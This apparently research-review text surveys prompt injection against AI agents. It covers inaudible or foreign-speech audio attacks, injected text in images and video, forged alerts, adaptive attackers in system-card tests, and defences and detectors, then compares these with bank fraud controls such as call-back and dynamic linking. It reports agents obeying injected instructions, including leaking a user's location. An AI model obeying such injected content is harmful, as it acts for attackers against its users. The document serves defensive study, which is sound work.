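If an agent listens through a microphone, an attacker may not need to supply a recording. *Piggybacking on Perception* studies an attacker who plays a sound near the device while the user is speaking to it. This attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and cannot control what the user says. The sound may be too high for humans to hear, distorted enough to pass for noise, or audible speech that the user may not understand, such as speech in an unfamiliar language or dialect.

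In the main test, the researchers digitally mixed the attacker's sound with the user's speech and gave the result to 11 models in a simulated environment with more than 50 tools. A language model compared each agent's tool calls with its behaviour when there was no attack. On average the agents followed the attacker in 49% of trials, but the rate varied by method, from under 6% for whispered instructions to 82% for one of the inaudible sounds.

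Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker most often, in 69% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite least often, in 27%. Flash-Lite's low rate doesn't make it a secure choice, because it completed only 42% of the user's own instructions even without an attack, while Gemini 3 Pro completed 93%. The researchers suggest that a model is easier to attack if it understands audio better. Qwen3-Omni-Flash was an exception, since it completed 93.5% of ordinary instructions but followed the attacker in 45% of trials, well below Gemini 3 Pro's rate.

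The attacks also reduced the share of user instructions completed correctly, from 76% to 25% across all models. A user who asks for the weather and doesn't get it has at least some sign that something went wrong. InkJect's victim would have had no such sign, because the web page arrived as ordered.

The researchers also played the sounds through the air. With the source half a metre from the device, the average success rate was 69% from directly in front and 28% from the side. At two to five metres, speech in a foreign language succeeded in 10 of 12 single trials on three other models. Twelve trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the attacker does not have to stand next to the user.

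Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory then used a Doubao AI Smartphone, a phone built around a Chinese voice assistant, without knowing when an attack would come. Inaudible sounds led the phone to carry out the attacker's instruction about 60% of the time, and few participants noticed anything. Participants often noticed the noise-like sounds, and they heard the foreign or dialect speech but frequently did not understand it. In a separate demonstration, the phone texted the attacker a link to the user's live location. The inaudible sounds required special equipment. The volunteers were also few and aged between 20 and 40, so the study is weak evidence of how the public would react. It is still stronger evidence of stealth than AudioHijack's, because the researchers asked people what they noticed.

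The proposed defence separates overlapping voices, checks whether the second voice belongs to someone else, and blocks the input if that voice seems to be giving an instruction. Averaged over the ten methods, it cut the attack success rate from 49% to about 14%. Its false alarm rate was at most 1.5% in four settings such as traffic and a bus, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room where several people were talking. An attacker who replayed or cloned the user's voice might pass the speaker check, and the researchers leave testing this for later.

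For doubtful cases, they suggest that the assistant ask the user aloud whether the request was genuine. But a spoken answer would come through the same microphone that carried the attack, so an attacker who could inject the instruction might also be able to inject the "yes".

### The same model attacked through images, sound and video

None of the studies so far shows whether one medium is more dangerous than another, because each used different models and attacks. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison in *Erase the Injected Region*. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni 1,000 test items in each of the three media. The attacker controlled one part of each item: a strip of text beside an image, a spoken passage inserted into a recording, or a short clip of text inserted into a video. The injected instruction told the model to print a string of random letters instead of answering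 the user's question.

Without any defence, the smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of the model followed the instruction fully or partly in 4.8% of cases with images, 18.4% with audio and 29.0% with video. The spoken instruction was longer and worded differently from the written ones, so the audio figure reflects the wording as well as the medium.

Hong and colleagues ran a second test with 75 varied instructions, such as to change the language of the answer or add unrelated content, worded identically in all three media. This time audio was by far the most effective. The table shows both tests and an earlier one from *ARGUS* by Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who created the original benchmark. Each figure is the share of test items in which the undefended model at least partly followed the injected instruction.

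| Test | Images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, first test, 3 billion parameters | 4.8% | 18.4% | 29.0% |
| Hong and colleagues, first test, 7 billion parameters | 9.4% | 12.4% | 18.7% |
| Hong and colleagues, shared wording, 3 billion parameters | 8.6% | 41.9% | 16.4% |
| Hong and colleagues, shared wording, 7 billion parameters | 20.4% | 59.2% | 18.6% |
| Lu and colleagues, 7 billion parameters, separate model for audio | 26.8% | 16.6% | 29.9% |

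No ranking of the media holds across all five rows. Images look safest in three of them, but in the fourth the model obeyed images slightly more often than video, and in the last it obeyed them more often than a different model obeyed audio. Even the tests with shared wording used different user questions about different material, and a language model judged the answers. The choice of instruction seems to matter at least as much as the medium.

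Chen and Ghadiyaram ran a more controlled test, presenting the same false answers with the same videos either as speech or as on-screen text. In all 12 comparisons, covering four models and three sets of questions, on-screen text misled the model more often than speech did. On the set with the largest effects, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the false answer 57% of the time when it appeared on screen, 43% when it was spoken, and 9.5% when the video was unaltered. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more resistant, at 41% for text and 32% for speech, and on simpler questions about objects in the video it stayed below 3% for both.

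These figures measure how often models gave misled answers rather than how often they obeyed instructions, which may explain why speech did relatively worse than in the shared-wording test. They still matter to someone relying on an agent's summary of a supplier's video. A video's maker controls both the picture and the soundtrack. When voice and text gave the same false answer to a question about the picture, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B repeated it 83% of the time, compared with 50% for text alone and 24% for speech alone.

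Chen and Ghadiyaram also asked people whether they could detect the added speech. At a level most listeners missed, the attack lost most of its effect, but it still raised the same model's rate of false answers on the broader question set from 18.3% to 25.1%.

### A trained defence that nearly eliminated the attacks

Hong and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni with their method, ERASE. In the first test, neither version followed any injected instructions. In the second test, which used instructions unlike those in training, the models followed at most 0.4% of them.

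The method uses two copies of the model. One stays fixed and receives the media with the injected part blanked out, so that it sees a white patch, hears silence or watches black frames. The other is in training and receives the attacked version. For each token of the answer, training adjusts the second copy to reduce

KL(P ‖ Q)

where P is the fixed copy's set of probabilities for the next token and Q is the trained copy's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets agree and grows as they differ. The trained copy thus learns to answer as it would have if the injected part had been blank. Because the rest of the picture or recording stays in place, it also learns to keep using it. After training, the model needs no help in locating the injected part.

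ERASE improves on Lu and colleagues' defence, which is also called ARGUS, by keeping the rest of the input usable. ARGUS looks for the internal activity that occurs when a model follows an injected instruction and pushes the model away from it. In Lu and colleagues' own tests, this cut the rate at which models followed injected instructions to 0.1% or less in every medium. Hong and colleagues found that ARGUS blocked the attack on the smaller Qwen model but often spoiled the answer. With attacked audio, the model answered 33% of the user's questions correctly under ARGUS and 60% under ERASE. The undefended model answered 61% correctly on clean audio.

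They also measured how much the injected part still influenced the model by comparing its next-token probabilities with and without that part. On this scale, where 0 means no influence, the undefended model scored 6.26 on audio, compared with 5.15 with ARGUS and 0.0095 with ERASE. Evidently, an instruction can still distort a model's output after the model declines to follow it. ARGUS also interfered with unrelated work. An approximate version of its final filter rejected 83% or 96% of answers to school mathematics problems, depending on the medium for which the researchers had prepared it.

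Simple warnings were much less reliable than either defence. When Lu and colleagues warned the models about injection, the rate at which they obeyed injected instructions fell from 26.8% to 11.4% for images but rose from 16.6% to 34.4% for audio. They suspect the warning drew the model's attention to the instruction it was supposed to ignore.

The near-zero figures for ERASE apply to a narrow kind of attack. Hong and colleagues prepared every attack in advance and did not adjust any to the defence. They say they have not evaluated adaptive attacks, which defeated most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. In both training and testing, each instruction also sat in a single region, separate from the useful material. AudioHijack spreads its changes through the sound, so silencing them would mean losing the recording too. A supplier's narrator could likewise put a request in the same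 sentence as a fact the user needs. ERASE may have taught the model to disregard insertions that look out of place, which is useful, but an attacker can avoid making such insertions.

### How little is known about video

No study described here had an agent watch a video with its soundtrack and then send, pay or delete something as a result. In October 2025, the survey *Agentic AI Security* still treated injection through video as a potential weakness of future agents, on the grounds that a video breaks down into frames and attacks on images work. Hong et al. and Lu et al. tested videos, but the inserted clips contained only text on a plain background, and the models were small.

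*MMA-SafetyBench* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on larger models. It tested nine models on 191 video-based tasks, with a forged system alert placed in the last frame that the model retrieved. An attack succeeded if the model's output followed the alert's instructions, for instance by giving a false label or returning a malicious link. The average success rate was 69%. It was 70% for GPT-5, 55% for Gemini 3 Pro and 47% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, all from 2025.

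That average was the highest of the five settings in the benchmark, ahead of desktop software at 64% and web pages at 43%. The comparison is unfair to video, however. A video attack succeeded if the model produced suitable text, while on a desktop or web page the model had to click inside the attacker's button, and some models that had accepted the forged instruction missed. Cui and colleagues judged the models' outputs and carried out no actions.

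The models' standing instructions also contributed. Some encouraged the model to handle alerts on its own or to trust urgent, official-looking messages. Cui and colleagues repeated the test with neutral instructions that described anything on screen as evidence, not orders, which helped most models a little. The attack's success rate fell to 62% for GPT-5, 50% for Gemini 3 Pro and 40% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the average for all nine models fell to 64%. The attack succeeded more often against one older model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision.

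In this benchmark, Cui and colleagues knew the steps of each task in advance and could put the alert in the final frame the model would look at. A supplier who uploads a video would lack this advantage because they don't know which frames an agent will choose. Sampling at Gemini's default rate of one frame per second, for example, could miss a message that appears only briefly.

Text that stays on screen avoids this problem, and *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) shows that it can change what models report. The researchers overlaid a wrong answer on video frames and asked six video models multiple-choice questions. The models ranged from one with 8 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy dropped substantially on all three sets of questions, even though the picture contradicted the text.

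## How often current models still obey

Most models in the sound and video studies were small or about a year old. The large commercial models of late 2026 follow injected instructions much less often, and in one browser test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 followed none. If real attackers succeeded no more often than that, asking a person to confirm an agent's payments over a separate channel would add delay but little protection.

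The most detailed figures are in system cards, where developers report their own tests of a new model. Anthropic's 2026 cards cover prompt injection in coding, software tool use, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and browsing. The last two include attacks that the model sees in screenshots. None of these tests uses sound or video, so the low attack success rates don't extend to a supplier's narrated video.

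### One attempt and two hundred

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

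If every attempt had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost certainly would. The observed success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, so attacks must have been much harder in some scenarios than in others.

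Anthropic's later cards describe a computer-use test with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. Opus 4.6's rates of 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so its test was probably the same size. In that case, all 200 attempts failed in three scenarios even without safeguards. If the other 11 were equally vulnerable, each attempt on them succeeded about 23% of the time, and ten attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 73% of all the scenarios, instead of the 86% that the formula predicts from the average success rate. In general, when some scenarios are easier to attack than others, attacks succeed in fewer of them than the formula predicts, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p.

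Other models show the same clustering. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers a newer one. The fourth column below shows the formula's result for the one-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Observed |
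|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

Because of clustering, the average rate is a poor guide to an individual operator's risk. Their combination of task, tools and model may resist hundreds of attempts or fail after three, and they have no easy way to tell which.

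A low success rate can be enough for an attacker with many targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that the same email, sent to a thousand inboxes, reaches every agent that summarises one of them. At a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand inboxes would yield one success on average. But if the agents run on the same model, an email that works on one is likely to work on others. Most such emails would then achieve nothing, and an occasional one would work in many inboxes at once.

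### The zero for browser agents

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, each attempted ten times. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that the model may have solved injection through the browser.

Anthropic got the zero result with auto mode on. Auto mode combines probes, which flag text in tool outputs that looks like an injected instruction, with a classifier that blocks tool calls it rates as dangerous. Without either, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts and in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Claude Cowork, the product in the test, always runs the probes, so its users are not exposed to that higher rate. A company that builds its own agent on the model might be, unless it adds its own safeguards.

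Auto mode made a much larger difference to weaker models. It cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% of attempts, across 81 scenarios, to one attempt out of 1,290. For Mythos 5, the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded fell from 71 to none. Anthropic switched on the probes and the classifier together, so it is unclear from the results which did more. But the classifier checks actions separately from the model that proposes them, which makes it an automated version of the confirmation that out-of-band verification would ask of a person. The best published result depends on a combination of defenses that includes this classifier.

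Even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true share of breakable scenarios could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, assuming the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that agents meet. In practice, the testers' choice of attacks is a bigger source of uncertainty. For the September version of the test, which had 110 scenarios, professional testers developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer models. Auto mode again let none through for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, but an adaptive attacker would have developed attacks against auto mode itself.

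### Gray Swan's benchmark

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark compares models from different developers. It grew out of the public competition that CAISI reported on and that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. The paper's co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, as well as staff of British and American government institutes, so companies whose models the benchmark ranks took part in the underlying work.

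The version that Anthropic reported in July had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, all aimed at irreversible harm such as leaking private data, destroying data or making payments the user did not intend. Gray Swan measures the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. For 15 attempts, it was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The Claude models ran without added safeguards. The others ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with added safeguards.

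By September, the benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts had risen from 2.0% to 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed the set-up slightly by leaving its ordinary misuse filters on, but the new attacks and scenarios are the more likely explanation for the increase. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rates, at 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2%, and most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%.

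Part of Fable 5.1's advantage may come from its release date. Contestants tailor their attacks to the models in the competition, so those models do worse on the benchmark. Anthropic therefore leaves them out of its September comparison. But a model released later still benefits from facing attacks written for other models.

On this benchmark, most of the remaining vulnerability is in tasks where the model works from screenshots. When Fable 5.1 operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools.

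Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but also that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI measured GPT-6 Sol's robustness at 99.99% against direct injection, where the attacker addresses the model, and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the second score is the share of single attempts that the model resisted, 2.87% got through, and at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed up to 25% of the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November.

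### What a stronger attacker did

Fixed lists of attacks become weaker tests as developers improve their models. In its July and September cards, Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks as a reason not to rely on such lists. For coding and computer use, it instead uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its own attempts and from human testers. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new ones.

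The table gives the September results for two models, both set to reason before acting. "Attempts" is the share of all attack attempts that succeeded, and "scenarios" is the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The added safeguards were the probes in the first three tests and auto mode in the browser test. The browser test used the testers' prepared attacks instead of Shade.

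| Test | Model | Attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios, no added safeguards | Attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, first attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
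| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

In the computer-use rows, the success rate of a single attack attempt fell from 17.8% for Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Opus 5, if the February test was comparable. Fable 5.1 obeyed the hidden instructions in two of 2,800 attempts.

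The coding rows, however, show that a low attack success rate depends on how good the attacker is. In February, none of 200 attack attempts in coding succeeded. Gray Swan then trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and Shade's success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, with the model and the 40 scenarios unchanged. Nobody has yet published a comparably strong attacker for screenshots, so the near-zero rates for computer use could rise as the coding rates did.

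Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test rather than a forecast. Shade practised on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks discovery with every attempt. That is a good reason not to expect nine attacks in ten to work in ordinary use. But a persistent attacker can practise on a publicly sold model without alerting any victim, and may need only one success if a large payment is at stake.

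#### When an older model answers

Much of Fable 5.1's trouble with coding came from a separate filter against misuse for hacking. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic's service has an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. In the Fable 5.1 test, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses against the first attacker. Attacks succeeded against 9.77% of Opus 4.8's responses and none of the 369 from Fable itself. Against the stronger attacker, Fable answered 2,826 requests directly and again followed no injection.

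Those zeros are encouraging, but they don't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune. The filter sent some requests elsewhere instead of to Fable, and those may have carried the most effective attacks. Gray Swan had also trained Shade on earlier models. In the browser test, where the filters intervened less often, 8 of the 29 successful attacks were against Fable 5.1 itself.

The effect also appeared in Opus 5. In July, before Anthropic included these substitutions in its tests, the first attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts and in 13 scenarios. In September, with Opus 4.8 answering 57% of the requests, the attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and in 27 scenarios. The substitutions did not worsen results on Gray Swan's benchmark, and Anthropic says it is working on the interaction between its filters. Still, a customer who chooses an agent for one model's low rate may have some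 requests answered by another model.

### What detectors miss

With detection probes on, the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 fell from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. If each attempt is equally likely to succeed, an attacker at that rate needs between five and six attempts on average. The benefit of the probes varied between models. Against Sonnet 5 without step-by-step reasoning, 40.30% of attempts succeeded with no probes and 37.51% with them.

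Detection may be harder on screens than in text. The probes cut Fable 5's failures by 75% in the first coding test, from 9.70% of attempts to 2.42%, but by only 23% in computer use, from 2.50% to 1.93%. Sonnet 5, again without step-by-step reasoning, did not show the same weakness, and its failures in computer use fell by 79%, from 4.86% to 1.04%. The computer-use test had only 14 scenarios, so neither result is firm, though Fable 5's would fit with BrowseSafe++, where detection was also weaker on screenshots. Detection is also limited for audio, because the best detector against AudioHijack needed access to the model's internals.

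Accuracy on a test set also doesn't show how false alarms can outnumber real detections when attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found roughly eight injected pages in a million, and the purpose-built detector in BrowseSafe++ has a 6% false alarm rate. At those rates, an agent that read a million pages would raise about 60,000 false alarms and catch at most eight injections. Even if injections were a hundred times as common, there would be about 75 false alarms for each one. A product can't stop work that often, so its designers have to make the detector less sensitive and accept more missed attacks. Anthropic's injection results include how many attacks the probes let through but not how many harmless pages they flag, so this trade-off is hard to judge.

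A detector that searches for suspicious instructions will tend to miss plausible ones, such as Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups or the extra problem in Howard's quiz. A check on the resulting action can use a more definite test, such as whether money is going to the usual account.

### Whether agents will always be vulnerable

According to The Decoder's report on Opus 5, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved. Some reasons for pessimism concern how today's models process trusted and untrusted text in the same way, and better training or a different design could weaken those reasons. An argument based on what any agent can know would be less affected by such changes.

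A supplier's video might end with a notice telling customers to pay into a new bank account. A genuine notice and a forged one can be identical. If the two are equally likely, even the best possible judge is wrong half the time, by Pant and colleagues' formula. More intelligence doesn't help, because the notices differ in who owns the account, and the video doesn't contain that information. An agent that acts on genuine notices because of how they look will therefore also act on some forged ones.

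The strongest reply is that the agent doesn't have to tell them apart, because it can refuse to change payment details on the authority of any outside material and report the notice to its user instead. It can also ignore instructions that the user's task gives it no reason to follow, such as forwarding invoices to a stranger. The fall from 17.8% to below 1% in computer use suggests that models have become much better at ignoring such instructions. A defence also doesn't need to be perfect, because most criminals will look for easier targets if an attack costs more to develop than it brings in.

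This reply is convincing for crude hijacking and for small sums. It is weaker for large payments, where the possible gain justifies many attempts by a criminal, and for requests that fit the task, as the VPI-Bench results showed. An agent that declines to act on the notice leaves the decision to its user, who has watched the same video and knows no more about the account than the agent does. The user then has to ask the supplier, using contact details that did not come from the video.

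## Out-of-band verification in fraud prevention

Companies dealt with forged payment notices long before they had AI agents. In business email compromise, a criminal poses by email as a supplier or senior manager, sometimes from the real person's hacked mailbox, and asks an employee to pay an invoice or change an account number. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center lists $3 billion in losses from it for 2025, behind only investment fraud at $8.6 billion. Most of the $3 billion was sent by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop. The figures include only losses that victims reported, so the true total is probably higher.

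Since a forged notice can look exactly like a genuine one, banks and companies also check the payment itself.

### Calling back on a known number

Suppose a supplier emails to say that it has changed banks. Under a call-back rule, the accounts clerk calls the supplier on a number from her own company's records and asks her usual contact to read out the new account details. She updates the file only if they match the email. The FBI advises people to look up the number themselves rather than use one that a possible scammer has supplied, and Australia's national cyber security agency gives similar advice.

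Pant and colleagues' formula for the error rate when genuine and forged notices are equally likely, ½ × (1 − TV), shows why the source of the phone number matters. If the clerk rings the number in the email, a supplier confirms the genuine notice and a criminal confirms the forged one. The answers are the same, so TV is 0 and she is still wrong half the time. Suppose she instead rings the number on file, and suppliers confirm 95% of genuine notices while criminals arrange a false confirmation for 1% of forged ones. TV is then 0.94, and her error rate falls to 3%. The 95% and 1% are illustrative, and the result for the number in the email doesn't depend on them.

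A criminal can instead target the phone number a company has on file for a supplier. They first ask the company to update the number, a request that looks routine, and send new bank details a few weeks later. The company therefore has to check new contact details as carefully as new account numbers.

A second conversation can also be convincing without being independent of the first. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the UK-based chief financial officer. By the Hong Kong police's account, the employee suspected phishing but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, AI-made imitations that the police believed the criminals had built from public recordings. The employee made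 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million), and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

The employee's doubts were sound. The criminals had supplied the call as well as the message, so the call was no more independent than a phone number in a forged email, although seeing several familiar colleagues would once have been a good reason to drop those doubts. The enquiry to head office was the first check made through a channel that the criminals had not supplied.

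### Tying an approval to one payment

Even when the account details are right, malware on a customer's computer can display the intended payee while sending the bank a different one. EU law requires strong customer authentication for most online payments, which means at least two of three kinds of proof: something the payer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the approval code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

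The regulation leaves the technical method open. One option is for the payer's device to compute

c = F(k, amount, payee, n)

where F is a cryptographic function, k is a secret key that the device shares with the bank, and n is a number used only once. The bank computes the same value for the payment it is about to make, and goes ahead only if the two results agree. A payer who approves €12,400 for a supplier thus produces a code that is useless for paying €12,400 to anyone else. Tying an approval to one exact action in this way is called binding. The EBA, the European Banking Authority, has explained that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code. A bank can therefore generate it and send it to the payer along with the amount and the payee's name.

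The code is bound less tightly when someone approves several payments at once. It must be specific to the total and to the listed payees, but the wording does not require it to cover each amount, so it could remain valid if money were moved from one listed payee to another.

Banks may also skip strong authentication for some payments. One exemption covers remote payments of up to €30, as long as earlier ones since the customer last authenticated total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The $3 licence fee demanded of AI agents on a website Zscaler found would be small enough to qualify. Another exemption covers payees on the customer's list of trusted beneficiaries. The customer has to authenticate to add a payee, but the bank can then allow later payments to that payee without authentication, so a criminal needs to deceive the customer only once, when the payee is added.

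Dynamic linking also works only if the screen shows the real payment, which it didn't in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. And it can't protect a payer who has been persuaded to send money to the wrong person.

### When the payer approves the fraud

In authorised payment fraud, the victim makes the payment. A typical caller claims to be from the bank's fraud department, says the customer's money is in danger, and talks the customer through moving it to a "safe" account. The bank's approval request is genuine and shows the true amount and payee, but it doesn't cover the caller's false reason for the payment.

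Manipulation of the payer has become the main fraud problem with bank transfers in Europe. In a joint report with the European Central Bank, the EBA (2025) found that strong authentication remained effective against the fraud it was designed to prevent, especially on cards. Total payment fraud still rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, though it stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all transactions. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025) reports that manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half of the €2.5 billion lost through bank transfers, and that its share had increased sharply in a year. According to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), manipulation was the dominant type of transfer fraud in nearly every reporting country.

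Criminals obtained more than €1.25 billion in a year by manipulating the payer. These are reported totals, not experimental results, so we can't tell from them how much fraud strong authentication prevented. Strong authentication may have caused part of the shift, if criminals turned to persuasion because stolen passwords were no longer enough.

#### The EU's next payments law

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation keeps dynamic linking and adds protections for people who are being manipulated. The final compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) requires banks to apply strong authentication when a customer raises a spending limit or changes contact details online. Authenticating changes to contact details makes it harder for a criminal to replace the phone number on file before attempting a payment. The text also requires the payer's and payee's banks to screen transfers for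 signs of fraud. The payer's bank must refund the payer if it cannot show that both banks did so, unless the payer acted fraudulently.

The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) describes a further measure against pressure over the phone. When a customer raises a payment limit through an app or by phone, the new limit takes effect only after a delay, four hours by default, so a caller who talked them into raising it would have to keep them convinced for that long. The customer can shorten or switch off the delay, but that change also takes effect only after the current delay has passed.

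Banks would also have to refund consumers who were deceived by someone posing as their own bank. A bank could refuse only if it had objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. The right to a refund would not cover people deceived by someone posing as a relative, courier or investment adviser. It would apply only to consumers, so it would not help a company that had paid a false supplier.

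The regulation is not yet law. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. The Portugal Brief gives 5 November, but Berryman cites the Council's own voting results. Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and its rules on payee names after 27 months. If it were published in January 2027, those dates would fall in late 2028 and spring 2029.

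### Checking the payee's name

A bank routes a transfer by account number, so a payment can reach a stranger's account even if the payer typed the supplier's name. With a payee-name check, the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name and account number match, and shows the payer the result before sending the money. Banks in the euro area have had to do this for euro transfers since October 2025. The Portugal Brief reports that the Bank of Portugal's service ran the check on 404 million payments in its first year.

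The check catches a criminal who gives a real supplier's name with an account number that isn't the supplier's, but only if the payer takes the name from their own records. If the payer takes both the name and the account number from a forged notice, the criminal can name a company they control, and the details will match. The check can confirm who holds the account, but not whether the payer owes them anything.

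The name check is also only a warning. The Council of the EU's text says that it must not prevent payers from authorising the transfer, so a caller posing as the bank can tell the victim to expect a mismatch and ignore it. Businesses that submit payments in packages through automated channels can agree with their bank that the check will run after they have authorised the package. The bank then makes a payment without asking again only in specified cases, such as when the name matches the account, so routine payments go through and people deal with the exceptions.

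Britain's largest banks introduced these checks in 2020 under the name Confirmation of Payee. Losses to invoice and mandate scams, which usually depend on substituting one account for another, roughly halved between 2019 and 2021, according to UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body. But losses to authorised payment fraud of all kinds rose by 39% in 2021, to £583.2 million. There was no comparison group, and the pandemic changed how people shopped and worked, so the figures don't justify attributing all of the fall, or any of the overall rise, to the checks. The pattern is consistent with a measure that stops payments to misnamed accounts but doesn't prevent other kinds of deception.

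Some evidence also indicates that criminals moved to avoid the check. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator ordered about 400 more firms to adopt it in 2022, partly because fraud was shifting to accounts at firms without it. This suggests that the check hindered fraud where it applied, but also that the fall in losses at participating banks overstated the benefit to the country as a whole.

### A second approver

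Under dual approval, one employee enters a payment and another has to release it. The banking software prevents the same person from doing both, so deceiving or bribing one employee is not enough to get a fraudulent payment sent.

How much this helps depends on whether the two people tend to make the same mistakes. If each of them misses a fraudulent payment with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability

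p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each approver misses 20% of fraudulent payments, two approvers whose errors are independent would both miss 4%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss 12%. At a correlation of 1, they would both miss 20%, and the second approver would add nothing.

Two approvers are likely to make the same mistake if they look at the same forged invoice, or if the second assumes that the first has checked it. A company can reduce this risk by having the second person make the call-back, which brings in information the first didn't have. The fake Arup call also exploited the tendency to rely on colleagues' judgment. Several colleagues seemed to be on the call and to accept the transaction, but the employee was the only person from Arup there.

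### What counts as a separate channel

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets login standards for federal agencies. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device that the user possesses and controls, and that a service can address individually and communicate with securely over an independent channel. The service creates a secret, typically a six-digit code, and the user transfers it from one channel to the other. The code must expire within ten minutes and work only once.

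This secret links the two channels to the same login. The EU's dynamic linking also requires a link to a particular payment, but this definition does not. A criminal who gets through the login can then try any action the account allows, unless the service requires verification again.

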